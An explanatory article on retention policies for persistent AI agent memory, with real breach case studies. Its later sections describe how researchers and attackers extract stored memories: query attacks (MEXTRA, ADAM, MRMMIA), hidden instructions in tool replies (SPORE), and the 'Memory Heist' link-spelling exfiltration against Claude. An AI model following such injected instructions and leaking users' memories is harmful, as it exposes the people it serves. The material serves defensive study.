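# Memory retention policies for persistent AI agents as a security and privacy control

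## What does a persistent agent remember, and what is a retention policy?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act through tools, such as those for searching files, running commands and sending messages. A persistent agent also carries stored information from one session to the next. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agent memory, gives as examples the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude, open-source agents such as OpenClaw, and commercial ones such as Meta's Muse. Each has a memory store, meaning the files, databases and indexes where it keeps what it has learned about its users, their projects and the computers it works on. An agent's retention policy is the set of rules for what goes into that store, how long it stays there, who can access it and how it is retrieved.

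All of this storage happens outside the language model. A model's knowledge sits in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. At each step, the software also gives the model a context window, a stretch of text that includes the user's request, some instructions and recent tool output. Nothing in that window survives the session by itself, so developers have to add memory as a separate component, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. A bigger window improves recall within a session, but nothing automatically carries its contents over to the next, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*.

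*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as persistent data stored outside both the model's weights and its context window. It distinguishes this from retrieval-augmented generation, the common technique of looking up passages in a fixed collection of documents before answering. An agent with memory writes data as well as reading it, and most of the problems start with the writing.

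### A login fault, from first message to deletion

Suppose Marta, who runs her company's payroll, cannot log in and asks the IT support agent for help. The agent reads the logs of the login server, at the internal address 10.4.0.17, and sees that the server has lost its connection to the staff directory. One log line contains the full connection details, including the directory password in plain text. The agent restarts the directory connector, then the login service, and Marta can log in.

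Marta is fictional, but there are real agents much like the one described. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's product for diagnosing faults in cloud services, handles tens of thousands of investigations a week, according to *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026), a post on Microsoft's engineering blog.

The session has produced four things the agent might keep: Marta's name, the server's address, the password and the repair procedure. Lin and colleagues divide a memory's life into six phases (write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, forget and roll back), and the four items fare differently in them.

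Agent software commonly saves a transcript of each session, including tool output, so a lasting copy exists before the agent has decided to remember anything. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that if a command prints a credential, the value is saved in the unencrypted session file. *Soei* (2026) examines five months of one developer's agent logs and finds 1,326 records with credential-like strings, spread over 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of them were in messages typed by a person. The rest were in the agent's own messages (654) and in what it passed to its tools (628), so the agent was mostly repeating secrets it had already seen. These counts cover only one developer's machine, and pattern matching also catches strings that aren't secrets. There were 208 high-confidence matches, for five distinct tokens. In a case from *SlotGuard* (2026), a debugging command that listed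 the running programs was enough to reveal an access key in one program's start-up line.

Azure SRE Agent also writes some memories deliberately. After a conversation has been quiet for 30 minutes, it writes a session insight, which Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* describes as the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and the dead ends. It also takes notes while it works, in files sorted by topic. Marta's role would go into `team.md` if she counts as part of the team, the server's address into `architecture.md`, and the repair into `debugging.md`. The password belongs in none of these files and gets into one only if the agent pastes in the log line as evidence.

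The nearest measurement of how likely this is comes from *AgentTell* (2026), which tested web-browsing agents. The agents wrote a private fact, such as the user's job, into memory in 93.3% of sessions in which the task needed it and in 25.5% of sessions in which it did not. The 25.5% figure may be too high for Marta's case, because a password is a more obvious thing to leave out than a job title.

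Storing memories involves a good deal of rewriting. In the agent service described in Microsoft's *What is memory?*, a language model merges similar entries and resolves conflicting ones. OpenClaw runs a scheduled background process called dreaming. According to its *Memory overview*, dreaming scores recent material, partly by how often the agent has recalled it, and promotes qualifying material to a long-term file. The output of both processes is derived memory, meaning anything the system produced from earlier records.

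A profile is derived memory. From several conversations, the system might infer that Marta runs payroll, prefers chat to email and works late at the end of the month, even though no single message contains that whole description. An embedding is also derived memory. It is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. A vector index stores these lists, so a search for "staff can't sign in" can find the note on the login fault even if they share almost no words.

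Zhou and colleagues found that each layer of compression, summary or fact extraction loses information. This loss doesn't reliably protect privacy because nobody has chosen what to remove, so a summary can drop a date but keep a password.

Three weeks later, somebody else cannot log in. Azure SRE Agent loads a short overview file at the start of every conversation and ranks past sessions on the same resource first in its results, so the note on 10.4.0.17 comes up at once. Retrieval copies the stored text into a context window, and from there it can pass into a new transcript. In the execute phase, the agent acts on the note, restarting the connector before the login service because that worked last time. A false memory planted by an attacker can do so much harm because a remembered procedure works very much like an instruction.

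An agent can share what it has learned simply by saving a good repair. Microsoft suggests asking the agent to turn the repair into a runbook, a written procedure that the agent uploads, indexes and follows when a similar fault comes up. If several agents work from the same files, each gets the others' notes. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests in which one agent reviews a system's full configuration for legitimate reasons and writes the result where a second agent can read it.

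Records of the login fault are now stored in several places and expire at different times. The table applies the lifetimes in Microsoft's *Security overview* and *Data Privacy and Residency* to Marta's case.

| Data in Azure SRE Agent | What it could hold of the login repair | When it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw query results | The log lines, password included | When the conversation ends, or earlier if the software condenses the context |
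| Conversation thread | Marta's request, the agent's replies, anything it quoted from the log | When someone deletes the thread or the agent |
| Session insight | Symptoms, cause, working repair | When someone deletes the agent |
| Memory files | Marta's role, the server's address, known faults | No fixed end; the agent removes what it finds outdated |
| User memories | Facts that staff told the agent to remember | When someone uses the `#forget` command |
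| Telemetry | Address, duration and outcome of each outbound call | According to the customer's own settings |

Discarding raw results is a sensible design, and it would remove the password if the agent never quoted the log. Microsoft also keeps the agent's own credentials in a separate service, outside the model's context. This protects those credentials but not a password that another program has printed in a log, because the log reaches the agent as ordinary data.

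Deleting Marta's conversation leaves behind the session insight, which is the lesson the agent drew from it. OpenClaw's forgetting goes further in one respect, since it removes the indexed text and vectors along with their source rows. But Lin and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, vector indexes, lessons, shared stores and audit records as places where a single item can leave derivatives, and it is difficult for a deletion command to reach all of them. Whatever someone can still recover after deletion is called residue.

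Developers also sort memories by content, using terms from psychology. The AEPD describes semantic memory as holding facts (Marta's role, the address), episodic memory as holding past events (the fault and how the agent dealt with it), and procedural memory as holding the rules for doing a task (connector first, login service second). It also describes a "shadow memory", which consists of the activity logs that every component produces. These logs are easy to overlook because their purpose isn't to help the agent remember. But if several tasks use the same language model, its logs can gather personal data from all of them.

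### How the contents get out

Information can leave the store by at least five routes:

- Someone who breaks into the machine can copy the files, and for Claude Code's transcripts Anthropic names file permissions as the only protection.
- Anyone who can talk to the agent can ask it questions, and even a routine request to read the recent tool logs can bring out a password that an earlier command left there.
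- A connected tool receives whatever the agent passes to it, so stored text can end up with the company that runs a mail or calendar service.
- Another user of the same store may receive Marta's entries if the search runs over everybody's memories at once.
- Administrators, auditors and investigators with a court order can read the store without breaking in, and the AEPD counts authorized staff who breach their duty of confidentiality among the risks of agent logs.

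Encrypting the disk helps against the thief but does little about the other routes, where the software decrypts the text and releases it as designed. An entry that has been deleted or was never stored cannot leave the store by any route. This is the basic reason to treat retention as a security control as well as housekeeping.

### The four decisions

A retention policy determines whether to admit a memory entry, how long to keep it, who may retrieve it and how to delete it. Goel and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the rules on what the system stores, and call the rules on what it retrieves a recall policy. It makes sense to treat these decisions together because they can partly substitute for one another. For example, a store that admits very little can have looser rules on who reads it. Someone must also have the authority to make these decisions. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving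 AI Agents* (2026) notes that the user, the agent, another agent or the organization may have written a given memory, and calls for explicit rules on who can create, approve, edit, delete, expire, condense or share it.

Security here means keeping attackers from using or altering what the agent knows. Privacy is more about where information about a person ends up. Goel and colleagues define it as contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow out of memory only in ways that fit the norms of the situation. The two overlap heavily, but the address 10.4.0.17 would interest an intruder while revealing nothing about Marta. If she mentioned that her account had lapsed while she was on sick leave, that would reveal something about her health but be of little interest to an intruder.

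Security and privacy overlap most in deciding what may enter memory. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* advises developers to block credentials, access keys, payment data and government identity numbers before they reach memory. It also tells them never to infer health, race, religion or politics, and to store such facts only if the user has stated them. The ban on credentials is mainly a security rule and the ban on inference a privacy rule, but one filter can enforce both when memory is written. In Marta's case, the password is easy to refuse because the repair works without it. Her name is nearly as easy to refuse, and European data protection law supports leaving it out by limiting personal data to what a stated purpose requires. The server's address is harder to decide on, because a repair note is not much use unless it identifies the server, but storing the address reveals a small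 part of the network's layout to anyone who reads the note.

The simplest way to limit how long an entry is kept is to set a time after which the system deletes it automatically. Microsoft's managed memory service lets developers set a default limit for everything that enters a store. Lin and colleagues note that without expiry or deletion, sensitive content can pile up indefinitely, which is bad for both aims. But a single limit doesn't suit all entries, because memories age in different ways. The record of the fault stays true, the address is wrong as soon as someone moves the server, and the restart order may fail after the next update. At Microsoft, sanchitmehta calls this staleness an unsolved problem. The team relies on timestamps and notes that mark entries as out of date.

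Who may retrieve an entry depends partly on how the store is laid out. The AEPD describes a range from one big repository, where the agent picks what to use, to a store split by purpose, case and user. Microsoft recommends enforcing such boundaries with access controls rather than relying on instructions to the model. Checking who is asking may be enough for security, but protecting privacy also requires checking why, since an IT colleague who is allowed to use the agent shouldn't learn about Marta's sick leave while fixing a printer. Goel and colleagues found that recall policies can reduce such inappropriate disclosure and made agents harder to mislead with planted memories, but also made them somewhat less helpful. Their tests cover one user's private memory in a chat setting, which is an easier problem than a help desk with hundreds of users.

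Thorough deletion, including of derived copies, serves both security and privacy until a break-in occurs. The two aims then conflict, because investigators want to know what the memory held, who read it and when. Microsoft recommends logging every creation, reading, change and deletion of a memory and keeping enough history to investigate incidents and undo damage, but acknowledges that this has to be balanced against privacy.

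Backups raise the same conflict. Say Marta leaves the company in June and has her entries erased, and in July the company restores a copy of the store from May after an attack. The restoration removes whatever the attacker planted, but it also brings back Marta's entries. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to reflect current deletions and access rules, so the system has to keep a record of at least which entries were erased.

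## Why would an intruder want an agent's memory?

An intruder who breaks into a company often starts on a machine of little value. A malicious program on a clerk's laptop runs with the clerk's permissions, and whoever controls it may not know what the other machines are called, who administers them or what security software they run. Learning this is part of reconnaissance, and some groups spend months on it.

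MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains a public catalog of attackers' methods under the name ATT&CK. It groups the methods by the aim they serve. Under the heading Discovery, MITRE lists more than thirty ways of "trying to figure out your environment", and most of them concern one of five subjects:

- **Accounts:** which ones exist, and which have administrator rights.
- **Hosts:** the other machines, their addresses and the services they run.
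- **Trust relations:** where one network accepts logins from another, so that access to a small subsidiary may lead into its parent company.
- **Defenses:** the security software, the backup system, and how many wrong passwords lock an account.
- **Routines:** who logs in and when, which an intruder can work out from system logs.

Most of these methods require the intruder to run commands or send network traffic, and a defender may notice either. An older MITRE guide to active defense describes discovery as a chance to watch intruders and control what they can see. Intruders also make mistakes. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, reports that the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon tried to copy an administrator's browser history across a network.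 The attempt failed, leaving an error in the event log, and the group had to get the history another way. The advisory also cites industry reports of the group adjusting commands and repeating them several times.

Reading what the victim has already written down is quieter than scanning the network. MITRE's *Remote System Discovery* notes that an intruder can learn about other hosts from files on the machine they already control. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* covers tools that store information, typically so that people can share it. On SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, MITRE expects an intruder to find things like network diagrams, technical documentation, work schedules and test passwords. An agent's memory store fits that description of a repository well, although its main reader is a program.

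### How a memory store could shorten the search

The argument that it would has five steps:

1. An agent that looks after computer systems learns many of the facts an intruder needs.
2. It writes some of them down and keeps them between sessions.
3. The intruder can get at the place where it keeps them.
4. Reading them is faster and quieter than discovering them again.
5. They are still true when the intruder reads them.

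Agents almost certainly learn and store such facts. Diagnosing a fault involves much of the same work as reconnaissance, because both start with finding out what each machine does and depends on. The table shows what an intruder could learn from the agent's memories of Marta and her login fault.

| What an intruder wants to know | How to find out by probing | What the agent may have stored |
|---|---|---|
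| Which machines matter | Scan for hosts and services | 10.4.0.17 is the login server |
| What depends on what | Map the connections between machines | The login server needs the staff directory and reaches it through a connector |
| Whose account is worth having | List accounts and groups, then work out people's jobs | Marta runs payroll |
| When activity looks normal | Study logon records | Marta works late at the end of the month |
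| What breaks easily | Test for weaknesses | If the connector loses its connection, people can't log in |

The right-hand column also contains information that a scan wouldn't find. A scan might show that 10.4.0.17 is running and accepts connections, but not that logins stop working when it can't reach the directory.

How easily an intruder can read the store depends on the product. Malware running under a user's account can read Claude Code's unencrypted transcripts. If the agent is hosted in the cloud, access to Marta's laptop may not be enough, and the intruder would need an account that can reach the agent.

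Reading a few of an agent's memory files is faster than mapping a network. It is also less likely to be noticed, though how much that helps depends on how closely the victim is watching. Volt Typhoon did much of its discovery with Windows' own administration tools, which blend in with normal work, and it often went unnoticed. A group that skilled and patient gains less from a ready-made description of the network than an intruder who is in a hurry or bad at hiding.

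The last step is the least certain, because agents' notes go out of date and sometimes were wrong to begin with. An intruder who relies on an old note may try to reach a server that has moved, and the failed connection could reveal the intrusion. But much of the important information changes slowly, since companies don't often replace their login system or change who handles payroll.

Where most of this is already in the company wiki, the agent's memory mainly saves the intruder some effort. It is more useful to the intruder when the agent works across systems with separate access rules. Marta can't read the login server's logs, and the server's administrators have no reason to know about her sick leave, but a single memory store can hold both if nobody has kept them apart.

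### Volt Typhoon, Okta and Salesloft Drift

The following break-ins are useful because investigators or the victims described what the intruders found in storage and what they did with it, though none involved an agent's memory.

CISA and its partners say Volt Typhoon aims to position itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. From one victim's file server, the group took diagrams and documentation for industrial control systems, relays and switchgear. At a water utility, it looked through the saved sessions in PuTTY, a program for connecting to remote machines. These included sessions for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, and CISA thinks they potentially gave the group access to those systems. The group also took an administrator's browser history and exported records of successful logons. Knowing staff routines may have helped it hide, since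 it seems to have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours in some cases.

All of this was presumably kept for ordinary reasons. Engineers need diagrams of the equipment they maintain, and saved sessions spare them from typing addresses. Deleting data earlier would have helped only in some cases. The diagrams had to be kept while the equipment was in service, though not necessarily on a general file server. Old browser history is much easier to do without. Deleting logon records would have been a mistake, because defenders need them to spot intruders. Volt Typhoon selectively cleared logs to hide its activity, and CISA tells organizations to store theirs centrally.

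The group also likely returned for new copies of one victim's account database, extracting it from three different servers over four years. CISA saw signs that some of the group's footholds had lasted at least five years. A time limit on stored data does much less against an intruder who can come back for newer data.

The Okta breach involved data that stays useful for a much shorter time. Okta runs login systems for other companies. When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, which records the traffic between a browser and a website. Okta (2023) warned that these files can contain session tokens, which are strings that show a user has already logged in. Anyone who copies a token may be able to act as that user without a password.

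*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's chief security officer (Bradbury, 2023), reports that an intruder gained access to support files associated with 134 customers between September 28 and October 17, 2023, and used tokens from those files to hijack the sessions of five of them. The intruder got in with the password of a service account, which is an account used by software rather than a person. An employee's work browser had saved that password to the employee's personal Google account, and the most likely explanation is that someone compromised the Google account or a personal device. The intruder therefore probably relied on forgotten copies of secrets twice, first the saved password and then the tokens in the support files.

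Deletion would have had to happen very early to help. The stolen files came from "recent support cases", according to an Okta notice quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), and the first customer reported suspicious activity only a day after the intruder's access began. A rule to delete files after 90 days would probably have protected few of the tokens that mattered. Removing tokens before storing the files, or deleting each file as soon as the support engineer had finished with it, would have worked much better. Okta later announced that it was changing its Help Center's data retention policy but did not give the new terms.

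The breach also supports the claim that reading stored files attracts little notice. Okta's investigators looked for the downloads for 14 days without finding them. They were checking the records of support cases, but the intruder had used a tab listing the files, which produced a different kind of log entry. They found the downloads only after another company, BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious IP address.

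Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects and speeds up websites, was one of Okta's customers. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues) describes how attackers used a token stolen from Okta to enter Cloudflare's Okta system in October 2023. Cloudflare contained the attack and began replacing thousands of exposed credentials, but it missed one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed nobody used them.

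The intrusion that followed is the closest documented parallel to an intruder reading an agent's memory. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that on November 15 an intruder used the leftover credentials to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. The intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "remote access", "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug tickets. Some of those tickets concerned known vulnerabilities and ways around multi-factor login, and at least one dealt with Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder opened only about one wiki page in a thousand, so a store's size is little protection if it can be searched.

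Cloudflare's security team received its first alert on November 23, eight days after the intruder entered the wiki. The intruder triggered it by adding a service account to an administrator group. By then they had viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76, most of them about backups, remote access and how the network was run.

Reading all this did not get the intruder much further. They tried to reach many other systems, including a server in a new data center in São Paulo, but Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys with stopping these attempts. Deleting old tickets might have removed some of what the intruder read, but staff presumably still needed the pages on how to run the network. Tighter permissions would have helped more, since one of the forgotten accounts belonged to an outside project-tracking application and had administrative control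 over the whole ticket system.

Earlier deletion would have helped most in the Salesloft Drift thefts. Many businesses had connected Drift, Salesloft's marketing tool, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the access tokens that the connection relied on, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

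In August, the thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, reports that the thieves first counted the records of each type, then exported them, and only then searched their copy for passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that they also searched for credentials for virtual private networks, which let staff connect to a company's network from outside. Google thinks the campaign's main purpose was to harvest credentials.

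Somebody had probably typed those credentials into a support case while trying to fix something, and the support team had no further use for them once the case closed. One of the queries that Google published could return up to 10,000 cases at a time regardless of age, so old cases would have been taken along with new ones. Deleting the text of closed cases, or just removing the credentials from it, would have left much less to find. But according to McDermott, some of the affected companies believe the thieves also wanted contact and support details for later attacks, and a business can't delete the contact details of its current customers.

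Agent transcripts have the same weakness as these support cases, because secrets stay in them after the problem is solved. An intruder who copies the whole store can search it offline without triggering the victim's alarms.

### What thieves have taken from agents

In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken a user's OpenClaw files. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords and valuable files from a computer and sends them to its operator. The Hacker News quotes Hudson Rock's technology chief as saying that this one was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf product that criminals have used since 2018.

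The malware stole a token for connecting to the agent, the private key that identified the user's device, a file called `soul.md` with the agent's behavioral guidelines, and the agent's memory files, including `MEMORY.md`. According to Hudson Rock, the malware had no component made for OpenClaw and used a general routine that looks for sensitive file types and certain folder names. But the company gives `.openclaw` as an example of those folder names. If the name was on the malware's list, somebody had put it there, and the theft was less accidental than the company suggests.

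Hudson Rock says the memory files "likely contain" daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and calendar events. It inferred this from an instruction in `soul.md` to be bold about reading and organizing things, which is a reasonable guess for this kind of assistant. The company also warns that a thief could take over the victim's whole digital identity, but this warning comes from its own AI system's assessment of the files and describes only a possibility. The stolen token would let a thief connect from outside only if the user had left the agent reachable from the internet. Many users do, according to a scan by the firm SecurityScorecard, also mentioned by The Hacker News, that found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations.

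Two families of worms that spread in 2026 through npm, a public library of JavaScript code, targeted agents more deliberately. A developer who installs an infected package runs the worm, which steals the developer's credentials and uses them to infect more packages. The security firm Socket discovered one of them, SANDWORM_MODE, in February. According to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, a summary of Socket's findings, the worm spread through 19 packages with names resembling legitimate ones. It collected keys for nine language model providers and planted a fake tool with instructions for coding assistants to gather the user's credentials.

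CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that SANDWORM_MODE also searched people's notes, messages and clipboard history. This is perhaps the best evidence that thieves value informal records as well as password files. An agent's memory contains similar material and may be better organized than most people's notes.

The second family is Mini Shai-Hulud. In May, it got into TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, where an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, found that the worm collected credentials from more than 100 file locations, including those of AI tools. According to VentureBeat, some of the files were configurations that connect the coding agents Claude Code and Kiro to outside services. These files contain keys and tokens and show which services the developer uses, though they are not memory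 in the sense of notes or transcripts. The worm also altered some agents' settings so that it would run again in later sessions (Tenable, *Your AI agent's config is now the payload*, 2026).

Thefts like these are hard to spot because coding agents read files, run commands and contact outside services all day. CrowdStrike studied 14 of SANDWORM_MODE's behaviors and found that only nine could produce a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting a customer. When the worm searched a machine for AI tools, its activity was indistinguishable from the routine health checks of development software. An intruder reading an agent's files would probably be just as hard to tell apart from normal activity.

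No documented intrusion was guided by agent memory stolen in these thefts. Hudson Rock could see what the malware took but doesn't report what anyone did with it. The evidence that agent memory is dangerous if an intruder gets it therefore comes mostly from wikis, file servers and support systems, and from thieves having started to collect agents' files.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that memory is harmless. Cloudflare could count the pages its intruder had opened because it had activity logs. Access to a folder of text files on a laptop usually isn't logged, and once a thief has copied the folder, the victim cannot see what the thief reads. So if stolen notes helped someone break into a company, the investigators might never find out.

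### Credentials can be revoked, knowledge cannot

The victim of a theft can cancel stolen passwords, keys and tokens. Okta revoked the session tokens in the stolen files on the same day it identified the files. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20, 2025, two days after the last known thefts of Salesforce data. Revoking a credential disables every copy, including the thief's, but the owner of a stolen note can delete only the copies they control.

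Revoking stolen credentials works only if the victim knows which ones were stolen. Cloudflare overlooked four credentials out of thousands, and a month later three of them let the intruder into its wiki, tickets and code. Stolen credentials are harder to identify if an agent has copied them into transcripts and notes that nobody thinks to check. Even quick revocation can't undo what a thief has already done, and five of Okta's customers had their sessions hijacked before Okta acted.

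A victim cannot revoke what an intruder has learned, and can at most make it out of date. Prince and colleagues explain that Cloudflare tried to do this so that the intruder could not use technical information about its network to get back in. The company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and wiped and reinstalled every machine in its global network. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it, and replaced it anyway. The work occupied much of the technical staff until January 5, about six weeks after the company discovered the intrusion.

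That effort was partly a response to stolen knowledge and partly a check that the intruder had left no hidden way in. Even so, Cloudflare disabled the intruder's service account 35 minutes after the first alert, but took weeks to deal with what the intruder might have learned. Most organizations couldn't afford a response like Cloudflare's, and many wouldn't know which facts to deal with first.

Stolen knowledge is often of little use without a credential, as Cloudflare's intruder discovered. A password is also more useful to someone who knows where to enter it. Larsen and colleagues advise victims of the Salesloft Drift thefts to search their records for the addresses of company login pages as well as for keys and passwords. The worst entry to leave in a store is one that contains both a password and where to use it, like the line in Marta's login log with the directory's connection details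 and its password.

Environment knowledge is harder to leave out of an agent's memory than a password, but once stolen it can't be taken back from the thief, so any protection has to be in place before the theft. When deciding what an agent should keep, an organization can ask how quickly it could make each entry useless to a thief. Marta's company could change the directory password in minutes and move the login server to a new address in perhaps a few days, but it can't do much about an intruder knowing that she runs payroll and works late at the end of the month.

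## Can outsiders extract memories without breaking into the store?

Copying an agent's memory files requires access to the machine or account that holds them. Outsiders can sometimes get memories without that access, because the agent can include them in its answers and in the text it passes to tools. This can happen by accident in ordinary use, but researchers have also tested how much an attacker can extract by causing it deliberately.

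### Asking the agent

*MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) describes MEXTRA (2025) as the first study of extraction from agent memory. MEXTRA's attacker can send the agent messages like any other user but can't see its code, its model or its store. The researchers tried the attack on two agents that saved past requests as examples for later tasks. One answered questions about hospital records and the other shopped on a website. Each attacking message had to make the agent retrieve stored requests and include them in its output.

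MEXTRA recovered 50 past requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent, using 30 messages against a store of 200 records. It generally recovered more from larger stores, and more when the agent retrieved more records per message. Agents that searched by comparing the spelling of requests leaked more than agents that compared their meaning.

The attack depends on several users sharing one store. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0, which makes a memory component for other developers' agents, now tie each user's memories to a unique identifier, so a stranger's questions retrieve only the stranger's own records. The attack still matters for an agent such as a help desk assistant if its owner has given it a shared store.

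*ADAM*, from April 2026, improves the choice of questions. The attack uses the agent's answers to estimate what kinds of records the store holds. It then picks the next question using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so that it doesn't keep asking about things it has already seen. Its success rate was up to 100%. Lin and colleagues explain that an attempt counts as a success if it recovers at least one record the attacker hasn't seen before, so this rate doesn't mean that the attack emptied the store.

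Chen and colleagues studied a narrower problem called membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether the agent has stored a particular statement. Someone who suspects that Marta was on sick leave could learn a lot by finding out that the agent has stored that information.

Asking an agent directly doesn't work very well for extracting its memories, because the model can often guess the answer from related memories. In one example, the store recorded that a user checked a credit card balance in an app and that the app sent out promotions. It did not record that the user read the promotions there, but the agent answered as if it did. When the question also asked what in memory supported the answer, the agent replied that the user "likely" received promotions that way, which showed that it was guessing.

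Their attack, also called MRMMIA, therefore asks five questions about different details of the statement, each with a request for the agent's evidence. A second model scores how well the replies match. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged only 1% of the statements that weren't stored. It then recognized 45% to 91% of the stored statements, depending on the dataset and the memory system. In the tests that left out the requests for evidence, this figure fell to zero.

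The attack is much better at confirming a well-founded suspicion than at discovering secrets by guesswork, because even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false hits than correct ones when few of the guesses are in the store. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 statements, only 10 of which are stored. At the 72% detection rate from one of the tests, the attack would produce about seven correct hits and ten false ones.

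The experiments also used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and conversations about everyday life. The attacker must be able to question an agent that can read the victim's memories. For a personal assistant, that would usually mean getting into the victim's account, but at a help desk with a shared memory store, any employee could try.

### Getting the agent to tell a tool

Separating users doesn't stop an agent from sending a user's own memories to a tool. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SPORE that exploits this. The attacker runs a tool that the victim's agent already uses, such as a weather service, and can change its replies at any time without touching the agent.

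SPORE relies on a common design in which the agent searches its memory automatically whenever new text arrives, including text from a tool. An attacker who writes the tool's reply can therefore influence which memories the agent retrieves. If the attacker also gets the agent to follow a hidden instruction, the agent's next call to the tool will include those memories. Earlier methods put the instruction and the search topic in the same reply, which made the searches similar and retrieved the same records repeatedly. SPORE gives the instruction once and then sends only topics, choosing ones far from what it has already collected.

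Gao and colleagues tested this on stores of 200 records, mostly using a dataset of medical consultations. With unlimited triggers, users made 200 requests that called the malicious tool, and SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records from an agent running GPT-5-mini. It extracted 69.0% and 75.5% with two other models. When users called the tool only 20 times but kept chatting about other things in the same sessions, SPORE extracted 47.0%. With a single call in this setting, it extracted 14.0%.

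Another version of the attack extracted far more with one call, because it made the agent save the attacker's instruction in long-term memory. The user's later questions retrieved the instruction and restarted the extraction. After 200 everyday questions in new sessions, the attacker had 76.5% of the store. The researchers chose those questions to be related to the planted entry, but even fairly unrelated ones gave the attacker 42.0%.

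SPORE causes errors that someone would presumably notice if they kept happening. In the main test with GPT-5-mini, only 61.5% of users' requests got a proper answer, and most of the rest ended in an error. The attacker also needs to have a tool in use before the attack can start, and most of the results come from agents that the researchers built themselves. But SPORE also extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the researchers' test records on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents.

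On some platforms, the agent also sends the tool an access token that identifies the user. The attacker could use the token to sort the stolen records by person, which would make them much more useful for blackmail or impersonation.

The models in these experiments are no longer the best available, and newer ones resist some attacks. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), two older attacks never extracted private data from two GPT-5.6 models that used the Hindsight memory system, but a new attack that plants false memories succeeded 50.0% and 56.8% of the time.

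Telling the model not to disclose stored information has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues added an instruction not to transmit private data, which reduced SPORE's yield from 80.0% to 32.5%. Having another model look for hostile instructions in the tool's replies reduced it only to 54.0%. When Chen and colleagues told their agent not to reveal, confirm or deny its memories, MRMMIA's detection rate in one test fell only from 72.1% to 68.9%. It is hard for an agent to use a memory helpfully without showing that it has it.

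### The Memory Heist

In July 2026, the developer Ayush Paul showed that a web page could get personal details out of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes two kinds of memory in Claude's chat product. Once a day, the system condensed recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user and added them to every new conversation. Claude could also search the full conversation history when it needed something more specific.

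Claude could also open web pages. Anthropic had foreseen that a hostile page might contain instructions for Claude to put the user's details into a web address and visit it, which would leave the details in that site's logs. Anthropic therefore let Claude open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it.

The last of these permissions was the weak point, because the owner of a website decides what it links to. Paul made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page with links for the next letter. Claude could then spell out a name by following links, all of which the rules allowed, and the site's log recorded the name one letter at a time.

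The attack still had to give Claude a reason to do this. Simple hostile instructions were unreliable, and Claude treated a story about a loyalty program as suspicious. Paul eventually used a coffee shop website with a fake Cloudflare security check that required AI assistants to identify the person they were working for. According to Willison (2026), the site showed this check only to Claude, so a person who opened the same address would have found the trick harder to spot.

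The site obtained Paul's name, employer and home town while the conversation on the screen looked normal. That isn't much data, but a home town is a common answer to a security question, and the same method could in principle have spelled out anything else Claude remembered. Paul was the only target, so we can't tell from this demonstration how often the method would have worked on other people.

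Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping Claude's page-opening tool from following links in the pages it opens. Willison reported the fix on July 15, six days after the date on Paul's account. Baba Aissa (2026) also reported it in *« Les gens leur confient tout »*. Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the flaw internally.

The fix closed one route for extracting data but, as far as the reports show, left the memory unchanged. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes another attack, in which a link filled Claude's chat box with a normal-looking request and invisible instructions. In a default session, the attacker could reach conversation history and memory. Anthropic fixed the hidden-instruction flaw but was still working on the remaining issues when Oasis published.

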